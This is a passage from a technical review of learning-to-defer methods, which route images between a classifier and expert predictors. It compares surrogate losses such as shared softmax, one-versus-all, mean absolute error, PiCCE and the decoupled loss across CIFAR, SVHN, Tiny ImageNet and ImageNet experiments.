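Results like these show each router at a single balance between errors and fees, so they don't show how accurate TDEF would have been if it had used the experts as often as MILD did. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) instead compares methods at the same deferral rate, using a fixed classifier and one expert. The router scores every test image, then defers the lowest-scoring 25%, 50% or any other share.

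Repeating this for every deferral rate produces a curve that runs from the classifier's accuracy, when no images are deferred, to the expert's accuracy, when all are. Deferring images at random gives a straight line between the two ends. The whole curve needs one trained router, because changing the rate only moves the cut-off. In practice, the cut-off would have to be set using earlier images, so the rate on new images would differ slightly from the target.

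In one set of experiments on ImageNet, the classifier was a small network with 67.6% accuracy. The first expert was a network trained on the full training set, with 70.8% accuracy. Another was a dog specialist, trained on all the dog images and 4% of the rest, with an overall accuracy of only 43.1%. Soen and colleagues compared several ways to choose which images to defer:

- Confidence thresholding defers the images on which the classifier's highest class probability is lowest. It needs no training and uses no information about the expert.
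- The two-stage baseline adapts the 2023 method of Mao and others to a single expert.
- Two other baselines learn to predict how confident the expert will be, or whether the classifier or the expert is more likely to be right.
- The new density-ratio method gives each training image one weight for how well the classifier does on it and another for how well the expert does. It then learns a score that is low where the expert's weights are relatively large.

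The table gives system accuracy in percent at each deferral rate, first for the general expert and then for the dog specialist.

| Method | General, 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Dogs, 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 49.2 | 45.5 |
| Confidence thresholding | 70.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 56.9 | 48.3 | 44.3 |
| Two-stage baseline | 69.4 | 70.3 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 47.4 | 44.5 |
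| Predicted expert confidence | 70.4 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 59.5 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
| Predicted difference in correctness | 70.2 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 48.0 |
| Density ratio | 70.2 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 54.3 | 48.2 |

With the general expert, confidence thresholding is within 0.4 points of the best method at every rate. This expert is somewhat better than the classifier on all kinds of images, so the router mostly has to find the images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, and the classifier's own confidence is a good guide to those. Sending half the images to the expert is enough to get the full benefit, since confidence thresholding then reaches 70.9% accuracy, slightly more than the expert achieves alone.

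The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert. For one pair of networks, with accuracies of about 60.6% and 67.9%, confidence thresholding reached 68.2% accuracy at a deferral rate of 50%. The best learned router was less than 0.1 percentage points more accurate.

With the dog specialist, confidence thresholding trails the density-ratio method by 2.8 points at a rate of 25% and by 6.0 points at 75%. Thresholding defers difficult images whether or not they show dogs, and the specialist is poor at most non-dog images. At 75% and 90%, thresholding does worse than random choice. An even narrower specialist, trained on 2% of the non-dog images, produces similar gaps.

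Yet confidence thresholding beat the two-stage baseline in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three experts and four rates. This is a surprisingly poor result for the baseline, which trains on the expert's answers. It may partly reflect the adaptation, since Soen and colleagues trained the baseline's router for one fee, 0.05, and then moved its cut-off to reach the other rates. Their learned routers also receive only the classifier's predicted probabilities, not the image. We therefore can't infer from this result how confidence thresholding would do against TDEF in the experiments with several experts.

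A fixed deferral rate can also force a router to defer too often. With the 4% dog specialist, every accuracy in the table is below the 67.6% that the classifier achieves alone. Dogs make up only 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a router that must defer a quarter of the images has to send many others to an expert who is bad at them. The accuracies that Soen and colleagues report with and without dogs imply that the specialist is right on about 78% of dogs and the classifier on about 71%. Sending all the dogs and nothing else to the specialist would therefore raise system accuracy by about 0.9 points. That would be a deferral rate of 12%, which the table doesn't include.

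With several experts, fixing the overall deferral rate isn't enough to compare two routers, because they could still divide the deferred images differently. Relatedly, Cortes and colleagues leave out confidence thresholding because it is unclear how to set the thresholds when experts differ in skill and cost. Comparing routers at the same average fee, rather than the same deferral rate, would show which makes fewer errors for the money, although the answer would still depend on the experts' relative fees.

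## What did comparisons find when classifier and router are trained together?

Joint-training methods differ mainly in the surrogate loss, which determines how each training image changes the scores the network gives to the classes and experts. On the four standard datasets, models trained with the three main losses reach almost the same accuracy but send very different numbers of images to the experts.

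### The shared softmax

Mozannar and Sontag put the classes and the expert on one scale. A function called the softmax turns all the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Write $p_k$ for the share of class $k$, $\pi_j$ for the share of expert $j$, and $m_j$ for that expert's answer. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended the loss from one expert to $J$:

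$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log \pi_j$$

The first term falls as the true class's share grows, and the sum falls as the shares of the correct experts grow. Suppose a picture shows a cat, expert 1 answers "cat" and expert 2 answers "frog". The loss is then $-\log p_{\text{cat}}-\log\pi_1$, which is lowest when "cat" and expert 1 each have half the share. If expert 1 has nearly the whole share, the system will answer correctly, but the loss is high because "cat" has almost no share.

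Averaged over the possible labels of an image, the term $-\log p_k$ has weight $\eta_k$, the probability of class $k$, and $-\log\pi_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the chance that expert $j$ is right. The average is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights:

$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1+\sum_i\alpha_i}$$

In the earlier example, the classifier has a 0.6 chance of being right and the two experts have chances of 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing each by 2.3 gives shares of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.35. The order stays the same, so the best option still has the largest share, which is why the loss is Bayes-consistent.

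Mozannar and Sontag also tried multiplying the first term by a weight whenever the expert is right. A weight below 1 reduces how much the classifier is trained on examples the expert gets right, but the loss is no longer consistent. The gain of 6.39 points in their two-group example came from a weight of 0. With weights of 0.5 and 1, joint training only matched the separately trained models, because the straight-line classifier was still being trained to fit the expert's group.

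### One-versus-all

We recover an expert's chance of being right from the shared softmax by dividing its share by the classes' total share. In the example, dividing expert 2's share of 0.348 by 0.435 gives 0.8. Suppose the network overestimates expert 2's share at 0.45, and the classes' total share falls by the same amount. The estimate for expert 2 becomes 1.35, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate for expert 1 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.65, although its share hasn't changed.

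Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, showed that this happens in practice. Their synthetic expert for CIFAR-10 was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. With the shared softmax, the estimated probability that the expert was correct exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped those values at 1, the estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average. Their one-vs-all loss reduced this to 3.01 points, and system accuracy was at least comparable across their experiments.

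Their one-versus-all loss treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question: is this the true class, or will this expert be right? With several experts, it is

$$L_{\text{OvA}}=\phi(s_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\phi(-s_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\phi(\pm t_j),\qquad \phi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $t_j$ is the score of expert $j$. The sign in front of $t_j$ is plus if expert $j$ is right and minus if not. Because $\phi$ shrinks as its input grows, training raises the scores of the true class and the correct experts and lowers the rest. The estimated chance that expert $j$ is right is $1/(1+e^{-t_j})$, which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the other experts' scores. The ideal outputs in the example are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8.

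A drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. Routing can still be good when the probability estimates are bad, because the router only has to pick the best option. The loss with better probabilities therefore may not have the higher system accuracy.

### Mean absolute error

The newest of the three losses, from Mao and colleagues, uses the softmax shares without taking logarithms. With $c_j$ as the cost of consulting expert $j$, it is

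$$L_{\text{MAE}}=\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j+1-J\Big)(1-p_y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)(1-p_y-\pi_j)$$

This becomes much simpler when only errors cost anything. Suppose $R$ of the experts are right. The costs then add up to $J-R$, so the first bracket equals $1-R$. In the second sum, only the $R$ correct experts remain. Together:

$$L_{\text{MAE}}=(1-R)(1-p_y)+R(1-p_y)-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\pi_j=1-\Big(p_y+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\pi_j\Big)$$

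The loss is 1 minus the total share of the true class and all the correct experts. This is the chance that the system would answer wrongly if it picked an option at random, using the shares as probabilities.

The cat picture shows how this differs from the shared softmax. Only "cat" and expert 1 give the right answer, and in each row below they have 98% of the share between them:

| Share of "cat" | Share of expert 1 | Shared-softmax loss | Mean-absolute-error loss |
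|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 2.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.43 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 0.02 |

The system answers correctly in every row. The shared softmax strongly favours the even split, while the mean-absolute-error loss is indifferent.

The split then depends on how training proceeds. Each training step on the mean-absolute-error loss raises a correct option's score in proportion to the share it already has, so an option that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. An expert who knows three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is correct on about three times as many images as any single class label. The expert's score may therefore rise first, which would make the system defer more often.

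The same property can slow learning. If the only correct option has a share of 0.01, a logarithmic loss pushes its score up about 100 times as hard as a loss with this property does. This could be a problem with 200 classes, where every option starts with a tiny share.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) had already used the same total share for a single expert, but its loss takes the logarithm of that share. Mao and colleagues' proof for several experts rules out the logarithm. With a logarithm, their general formula would fall without limit if two experts were right and the true class's share approached zero.

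Mao and colleagues also proved an H-consistency bound for the mean-absolute-error loss. Apart from a correction for models of limited flexibility, the excess deferral loss is at most $n+J$ times the excess surrogate loss, where $n$ is the number of classes and $J$ is the number of experts. For Tiny ImageNet with two experts, that factor is 202, so the bound allows an error rate 20 percentage points above the best possible even when the surrogate loss is only 0.001 above its minimum. The bound is too loose to predict which loss will do better on these datasets.

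### The first comparisons

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag compared the shared softmax, which trains the classifier and router together, with methods that don't train them this way. On CIFAR-10, the shared softmax beat the confidence method, which trains its models separately, by an average of 1.01 percentage points in system accuracy across experts who know different numbers of classes.

It beat by 1.94 points another baseline, which trains a router to recognise the expert's classes and defers whenever the router detects one. That rule would be ideal if the router identified the classes perfectly. But a real router will sometimes mistake a ship for an airplane. Because the baseline ignores the classifier's confidence, it then sends the image to an expert who can only guess, even if the classifier is confident that it is a ship.

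The gain was much larger with little data. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knows five classes, joint training reached 70.12% and the confidence method 62.33%. The expert alone would score 55%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the larger gain partly to the confidence method having to train two networks, while their method trains one. That can't fully explain the gains on the full dataset, because joint training gave identical results when the classifier and router had separate networks.

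On CIFAR-100, joint training beat the confidence method by an average of 1.60 points when the expert could classify between 30 and 90 classes. The two methods did about equally well when the expert could classify fewer or more.

These experiments suggest that training the classifier and router together can help, especially when data are scarce. They provide less evidence about which joint loss to use. Mozannar and colleagues compared several joint losses in 2023, using the same kind of expert on CIFAR-10 and a small network with three convolutional layers. Their loss beat the next-best method by 0.8 points on average and 2.8 points at most. However, the version they tested adds an ordinary classification loss and adjusts the router's threshold, with both settings chosen on a validation set. In general, that version lacks the theoretical guarantee that motivated the loss.

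### Why the deferral ratio can vary so much

A breakdown by class helps explain why similar accuracies can come with different deferral ratios. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, generalised the shared softmax and tested their version on CIFAR-10 with two specialists. Expert 1 always recognises the first three classes, expert 2 always recognises the next three, and both guess on everything else. System accuracy was 92.19%, compared with 91.39% for one-versus-all. Their method divided the images like this:

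| True class | Kept by classifier | Sent to expert 1 | Sent to expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile, bird | 46.8% | 49.7% | 3.6% |
| Cat, deer, dog | 33.6% | 3.3% | 63.1% |
| Frog, horse, ship, truck | 92.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

The router left nearly half of the images in expert 1's domain to the classifier, although expert 1 never makes a mistake there. If a picture obviously shows an airplane, the classifier and the expert are both almost certain to be right, so the deferral loss is about the same whichever one answers. The router sent more of the cats, deer and dogs to an expert, probably because the classifier is less accurate on them.

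The table also shows that about 4.9% of all test images went to an expert who could only guess. Nine in ten of those guesses should be wrong, so misrouting accounts for about 4.4 of the 7.8 percentage points of error. The classifier's own mistakes account for the rest.

### The four-dataset comparison

In 2025, Mao and colleagues compared the three losses on all four datasets, using their two specialists, each of which is right on 30% of the classes and always wrong on the rest. One baseline is Mao et al.'s 2023 loss, which is identical to the shared softmax in these settings. The other comes from Verma and colleagues and must be their one-versus-all loss, since their softmax version would duplicate the first baseline.

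The table gives system accuracy, with the standard deviation over five runs, and the percentage of images that went to each predictor.

| Dataset | Loss | System accuracy (%) | Classifier | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-versus-all | 91.85 ± 0.08 | 62.88 | 11.23 | 25.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared softmax | 91.98 ± 0.09 | 66.63 | 13.65 | 19.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean absolute error | 92.21 ± 0.18 | 38.79 | 30.45 | 30.76 |
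| CIFAR-100 | One-versus-all | 64.13 ± 0.15 | 39.77 | 35.95 | 24.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shared softmax | 64.93 ± 0.22 | 49.19 | 27.69 | 23.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean absolute error | 65.39 ± 0.31 | 34.38 | 30.52 | 35.10 |
| SVHN | One-versus-all | 95.91 ± 0.08 | 64.66 | 25.96 | 9.38 |
| SVHN | Shared softmax | 95.78 ± 0.06 | 78.93 | 10.09 | 10.98 |
| SVHN | Mean absolute error | 96.08 ± 0.11 | 27.11 | 43.42 | 29.47 |
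| Tiny ImageNet | One-versus-all | 50.61 ± 0.50 | 46.96 | 25.59 | 27.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Shared softmax | 50.89 ± 0.49 | 45.56 | 37.88 | 16.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mean absolute error | 51.13 ± 0.56 | 21.68 | 32.60 | 45.72 |

The mean-absolute-error loss has the highest average accuracy and defers the most on every dataset, but its accuracy lead over the next-best loss is only 0.17 to 0.46 points. Its weak learning signal doesn't seem to have lowered its accuracy, even with 200 classes.

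All three systems score about 51% on Tiny ImageNet, which is low for this set-up. The experts are always right on the classes they know, so a perfect router would get 60% of the answers right from them alone, even if the classifier were always wrong. With the mean-absolute-error loss, expert 2 received 45.7% of the test images, although its classes make up only 30% of them, and expert 1 also received more than its share. At least 18% of the test images therefore went to an expert that was certain to get them wrong. The router makes these mistakes because it often fails to identify an image's class.

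The comparison doesn't include the classifier's accuracy without experts, so we can't tell how much deferral contributed to the results. This matters most for SVHN, where the shared softmax reached 95.78% while its classifier classified almost four fifths of the images itself.

### SVHN and the cost of asking people

On SVHN, the shared softmax deferred 21% of the images and the mean-absolute-error loss deferred 73%, but their accuracies differed by only 0.30 points. The 73% is close to the share of images that the experts know. With the digits in numerical order, expert 1 knows 42.2% of the test images and expert 2 knows 29.9%. The mean-absolute-error loss sent 43.4% to expert 1 and 29.5% to expert 2.

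The ratios could match even if images were misrouted, but few can have been, because these experts are always wrong outside their domains and the system made errors on only 3.92% of the images. At least 95% of the images in an expert's domain must therefore have gone to that expert. The shared softmax left most of those images to the classifier, which usually got them right too.

Suppose the experts were people and an organisation processed 10,000 such images a day. The shared softmax would send them about 2,100 images, and the mean-absolute-error loss would send about 7,300. The extra 5,200 consultations would produce 30 more correct answers, or one for every 173 consultations. The mean-absolute-error loss has the lower deferral loss here because the experiment sets no penalty for consulting an expert. If both routers made the same choices under a penalty of more than about 0.006 per consultation,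 the shared softmax would have the lower deferral loss.

The synthetic experts never err in their own domains, but people make mistakes. The mean-absolute-error loss relies on the experts much more than the shared softmax does, so its lead of 0.30 points would disappear if they were wrong on about 0.6% of the images in their domains. Netzer and colleagues estimated human accuracy on SVHN at 98.0%. If the experts were that accurate within their domains and the routers made the same choices, the mean-absolute-error loss would give about 94.7% accuracy and the shared softmax about 95.4%. This shows how much the small lead depends on perfect experts, but it isn't a prediction of which method would win, because training with fallible experts would change the routers.

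Heavy deferral could also be a problem when no expert is available. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to complement a person may have a high error rate on the inputs it usually defers. The mean-absolute-error loss carries the same risk, because it doesn't penalise a classifier for failing to learn an image that an expert gets right. The SVHN classifier might do badly if it had to read the digits 0 to 5 by itself, but system accuracy doesn't measure this.

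### The test with a perfect solution

Mao and colleagues set out to show that their loss matches existing losses on the four image datasets. They claim it is better only in the realizable case, where some model in the chosen set makes no errors. They demonstrate this with artificial data, extending a test that Mozannar and colleagues designed for one expert.

In the original test, each input is a point in 30 dimensions, drawn from a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters with random centres and spreads). A random flat boundary divides the space into a region for the classifier and a region for the expert. In the classifier's region, a second flat boundary separates the two labels, and the expert is wrong 30% of the time. In the expert's region, the labels are uniformly random, but the expert always predicts them correctly. A linear classifier and a linear router can therefore achieve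 zero error if training finds both boundaries.

The shared softmax handles this poorly because it keeps training the classifier in the expert's region. The labels there are random, so the loss is lowest when the two classes have equal scores. In the other region, it is lowest when the scores are far apart. A linear function can't be flat on one side of a boundary and steep on the other, so the model can't minimize the loss in both regions. A deep network is much more flexible, which may be one reason the three losses perform so similarly on images.

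The mean-absolute-error loss avoids the conflict because the class scores don't matter once a correct expert has nearly the whole share. If a model always makes the right choice, multiplying all its scores by an increasingly large number brings the chosen option's share towards 1 on every input, and the loss towards 0. A model that makes a wrong choice gives a wrong option the largest share, which is at least $1/(n+J)$, so its loss on that input can't approach 0. Minimising the surrogate loss therefore leads to a model without errors. With the shared softmax, the loss on an input can't fall below $2\log 2\approx1.39$ when one expert is right, even if the system chooses correctly.

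Mozannar and colleagues found that their loss came close to zero error in this test, while the shared softmax, one-versus-all and the other existing methods did not. An exact search for the best boundaries also succeeded, but it becomes slow on large datasets. They then added noise so that no linear classifier and router could be perfect together. With 1,000 training points, the lowest possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact search reached 11.2%, their loss 17.8%, and the best existing method, the shared softmax, 21.4%.

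The version by Mao and colleagues has two experts. A randomly chosen linear model determines who should answer each input, and each expert is right only on the inputs assigned to it. The mean-absolute-error loss and a close variant reached nearly 100% system accuracy, but the shared softmax and one-versus-all losses did not.

This confirms the theorem under the conditions it assumes, but the image datasets don't appear to meet them, since even the best systems in the four-dataset table made errors on 4% to 49% of the images. Mozannar and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can always find a good linear pair, even when a perfect one exists, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Ordinary training still found one in their experiments.

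This guarantee may be a poor guide to how a loss performs on images. Mozannar and Sontag adapted an older mixture-of-experts loss from Madras and colleagues and proved that the adapted loss is realizable-consistent too. When they trained with it on CIFAR-10, the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, and the system learned never to defer.

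## What happens to the ranking when more experts are added?

The image comparisons above used one or two experts. In tests with 4 to 32 experts, the order of the methods changes from one test to another, and several joint-training losses produce less accurate systems as the pool grows. A larger pool would not make a perfect router less accurate, because it never has to use the added experts.

### Why extra experts can make the classifier worse

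The shared-softmax loss has one reward term for the true label and one for each correct expert. Montreuil and colleagues work out the effect on a single training image. If six of eight experts are correct, the image has seven reward terms, only one of which is for the label, and it counts seven times as much as in ordinary training.

The weights can become very uneven. In a pool of twenty animal experts, about fifteen name a beaver correctly, so a picture of a beaver counts about sixteen times as much as in ordinary training. A picture of a bottle counts only about 1.2 times as much, because all twenty experts have to guess. Training therefore concentrates on pictures that many experts already get right, where the classifier is needed least.

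Extra experts also shrink the share left for the labels. Suppose an image has two possible labels, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a single expert is right with probability 0.9. The ideal shares are 0.32 and 0.21 for the labels and 0.47 for the expert. Adding three exact copies of the expert reduces the labels' shares to 0.13 and 0.09, and each expert's share is 0.20. The best choice stays the same, but the gap between the labels narrows from 0.11 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the right label harder to learn, so the classifier underfits and ends up less accurate than the same network could be.

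Researchers had already seen underfitting with a single expert, but only when consulting the expert carried a fee. According to Liu and colleagues, Narasimhan and others (2022) found that the fee adds a form of label smoothing, which moves part of the training target from the true label to the other labels. Liu and others (2024) found that the effect grows with the number of classes. Both groups proposed remedies that remove this smoothing, so they don't help when there is no fee and the underfitting comes from the number of experts.

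### Rewarding one expert per image

A simple fix would be to reward only the expert that the router currently favours, and only if that expert is right. But the loss would then jump whenever the favourite changed from an expert who is right about the image to one who is wrong. Liu and colleagues avoid the jump by considering only the experts who are right, and rewarding whichever of them has the largest share. They call the method PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". With the shared softmax, the loss is

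$$L_{\text{PiCCE}}=-\log p_y-\log \pi_{j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_{j:\,m_j=y}\pi_j$$

An image now has at most two reward terms, however many experts are right, and the second disappears if every expert is wrong. The classes' ideal total share is $1/(1+V(x))$, where $V(x)$ is the probability that at least one expert is right. Since $V(x)$ is at most 1, this share never falls below a half. With the shared softmax, the classes' share would be about 6% for the beaver image and twenty animal experts.

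Liu and colleagues tested PiCCE with their animal experts on CIFAR-100 and their dog experts on ImageNet. They trained a 28-layer network for 200 passes on CIFAR-100 and the smaller MobileNet-v2 for 90 passes on ImageNet. Each pool had 4 to 20 experts, with no fees. They also applied the same change to one-versus-all. The table gives the system's error rate in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Experts | Base loss | Original, 4 experts | Original, 20 experts | PiCCE, 4 experts | PiCCE, 20 experts |
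|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Shared softmax | 18.5 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Animals | One-versus-all | 19.5 | 22.9 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| Animals, overlapping | Shared softmax | 16.1 | 19.2 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Animals, overlapping | One-versus-all | 17.1 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 17.7 |
| Dogs | Shared softmax | 42.7 | 48.0 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| Dogs | One-versus-all | 45.8 | 66.6 | 42.4 | 42.3 |
| Dogs, overlapping | Shared softmax | 41.6 | 46.4 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
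| Dogs, overlapping | One-versus-all | 44.6 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 |

Both original losses do worse with twenty experts in every set-up, by 2.6 to 20.8 points. With PiCCE, the error rate changes by at most 1.2 points.

The largest increase, for one-versus-all with dog experts, must come mainly from the classifier. With twenty experts, that system deferred only 16.1% of the images, so even if every deferred answer was wrong, the classifier misclassified at least 60% of the images it kept. With four experts, it misclassified at most 52% of the images it kept.

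Liu and colleagues also attribute this increase to shrinking shares, but that explanation doesn't fit one-versus-all well. Its outputs don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the ideal value for each class stays the same however many experts are added. Something else about training with many experts must be lowering its accuracy.

These experiments are stronger evidence that PiCCE prevents harm than that it makes good use of new experts. Going from four dog experts to twenty adds specialists for 80 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and each specialist is 13 percentage points better on its breeds than the other dog experts. Even a router that identified every dog's breed correctly would therefore gain at most about one percentage point, compared with the 0.8 points gained by PiCCE with the shared softmax.

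The table also lacks a classifier trained without experts. None of the ImageNet systems reaches 59% accuracy, while the small ImageNet classifier in Soen and colleagues' experiments reached 67.6% alone. The networks and training may differ too much for a fair comparison, but it isn't clear that any of these systems benefits from its experts.

### What happens to the experts PiCCE doesn't pick

Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE treats a correct expert as wrong whenever another correct expert has a larger share. Suppose a generalist has a share of 0.30, a specialist has 0.20, and both are right about an image. The training step raises the generalist's score and lowers the specialist's with equal strength. The generalist's lead grows, so the same thing happens on the next image that both get right.

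The test used the artificial data described earlier, in which a rare group makes up 15% of the inputs. On that group, a specialist is right about 75% of the time and a generalist about 60%. The classifier should answer everything else. Over five runs, the router trained with PiCCE never sent an input from the rare group to the specialist. System accuracy was 84.3%, slightly below the 85.5% that an ideal classifier would reach without any experts. One-versus-all sent 98.8% of the rare group to the specialist and reached 87.5%.

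This seems to contradict a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They prove that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if adding the best expert to any group gives a higher chance that someone in the group is right than adding any other expert would. With only two experts, this condition means that one is more accurate than the other, which is true here.

This happens because the loss has two stable arrangements on the rare group. When the generalist has the larger share, the loss rewards the generalist on 60% of inputs and the specialist on the 20% that only the specialist gets right. When the specialist has the larger share, the loss rewards the specialist on 75% and the generalist on 5%. Either way, the expert with the larger share receives more reward and keeps the larger share. The average loss is 2.36 in the first arrangement and 2.10 in the second, so the minimum does favour the specialist, as the theorem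 states. But moving from the first arrangement to the second would mean raising the loss before lowering it, and ordinary training moves toward lower loss.

The dog experiment could hardly have revealed this problem. If a router sent every dog to the same one of the twenty experts, system accuracy would be at most 1.2 percentage points lower than if it always chose the right specialist. Liu and colleagues report how many images the system deferred, but not which experts received them.

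### A separate output for each expert

The remedy that Montreuil and colleagues propose, the decoupled loss, takes the experts out of the softmax. The classes have a softmax of their own, and each expert has a yes-or-no output $u_j$, which estimates the chance that the expert is right:

$$L_{\text{dec}}=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ is right and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets how much the expert outputs count in training. The router compares the largest class probability with the largest $u_j$. As with one-versus-all, the ideal outputs are the true probabilities, so adding another expert doesn't change them. Training raises the output for every correct expert, whatever the others answered.

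Unlike with the decoupled loss, the class outputs in one-versus-all don't have to add up to 1. During training, three classes might get 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the best expert 0.70. The classifier would then keep the image, although two labels can't have 77% and 73% chances of being the correct one. With class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the image would go to the expert, whose 0.70 is higher than all three.

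Montreuil and colleagues also prove a bound for the decoupled loss. The excess deferral loss is at most $2\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss if $\lambda/J$ is at least 1/4. That factor doesn't grow with the number of experts, but the surrogate loss has a term for each expert, so estimation errors of the same size can add up to a larger excess in a larger pool. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that performance will stay the same as experts are added.

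### Redundant experts on CIFAR-10

Montreuil and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-10 using the redundant experts described earlier. The best expert is right about 70% of images, the next about 69%, and so on down to 39% for the thirty-second. A weaker expert is never right about an image that a stronger one gets wrong, so adding weaker experts doesn't change the best possible accuracy.

They trained ResNet-12, a 12-layer network, for 80 passes and averaged four runs. The comparison includes a classifier trained without experts, as well as the asymmetric softmax, an earlier loss by Cao and others. That loss gives the classes their own softmax but uses the class scores to estimate each expert's accuracy, so errors in those estimates still affect the classifier. The first three columns of figures give system accuracy in percent. The last two describe the pool of 32 experts, with classifier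 accuracy measured on all images, including those the system deferred.

| Loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts | Classifier accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 95.7 |
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 100 |
| One-versus-all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 63.6 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 48.4 |
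| Shared softmax | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 | 87.2 | 30.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 0 |

Only the decoupled loss does better than using the classifier without experts. The other five losses do worse than this at every pool size. The decoupled system defers about 4% of the images, and its classifier would have been right on only about half of those.

Underfitting explains little of the shared softmax's result. With 32 experts, its classifier is 3.6 points less accurate than the classifier alone, but the whole system is 19.6 points less accurate. Most of the loss comes from deferring 70% of the images to experts who are right at most 70% of the time. PiCCE keeps its accuracy level as the pool grows, as it was designed to, but it also defers too many images. With eight experts, it defers 38% of them, and its classifier would have been right on about three quarters of those.

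The ranking here partly reverses the one from the animal and dog experiments. The shared softmax made 18.6 fewer errors per 100 images than one-versus-all with twenty dog experts, but one-versus-all is ahead by 16.8 points with 32 redundant experts. One-versus-all also beats PiCCE, which it lost to throughout the other experiments, at all three pool sizes. The two studies used different datasets, networks and experts, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order.

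The decoupled loss had a small advantage in this test because Montreuil and colleagues set its weight $\lambda/J$ to 1/2 using the same 5,000 held-out images on which they report accuracy, and tuned no such weight for the other losses. The tuning might matter for a lead of about one point over the classifier alone, but it can't plausibly explain leads of 6 to 21 points over PiCCE and the shared softmax. The comparison with one-versus-all is harder to interpret because that loss gives each expert output a weight of 1, so the two methods differ in this weight as well as in how they treat the classes.

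### Why the mean-absolute-error loss collapsed

On CIFAR-10, the mean-absolute-error loss had the highest accuracy in its designers' 2025 comparison, by a small margin. In the redundant-expert test, the same loss produces a system that defers every image, with a classifier that does no better than guessing. These are the main differences between the two tests:

| | 2025 comparison | Redundant experts, 2026 |
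|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 2 | 8, 16 or 32 |
| When an expert is right | Always on its own 30% of classes, never on others | On 39% to 70% of images, whatever they show |
| Experts right on one image | At most one | Often many or none |
| Network | ResNet-16 | ResNet-12 |
| Optimiser | Adam, batches of 1,024 images | AdamW |
| Passes through the training images | 200 | 80 |

The 2026 test isolates only the effect of increasing the pool from 8 to 32 experts, which makes no difference because the system has already collapsed at 8. It doesn't include a pool of two experts, or a pool of specialists, with the other settings unchanged. Neither study varies the network or the optimiser separately.

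In other experiments by Montreuil and colleagues, systems trained with this loss didn't always defer everything. On the artificial data with a specialist and a generalist, the system never deferred. On another artificial dataset, with four experts, the classifier kept 32% of the inputs; the ideal was 40%. With five trained models as experts on a dataset about forest cover, the system deferred everything, as it did with human labels for CIFAR-10 images. The data and networks changed along with the number of experts, so these results don't establish how many experts it takes to cause a collapse.

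Montreuil and colleagues blame a weak training signal. Let $S$ be the total share of the true class and all correct experts. The combined upward push on those options is $S(1-S)$, which is at most 1/4 and vanishes as $S$ approaches 0. They conclude that the network can't make meaningful updates.

However, at the start of training the signal is stronger with eight experts, where the loss fails, than with the two specialists from 2025. Suppose the ten classes and eight experts begin with equal shares. On an image that every expert gets right, $S$ is 9/18 and the push has its maximum value of 0.25. With the two specialists, $S$ is at most 2/12 and the push at most 0.14.

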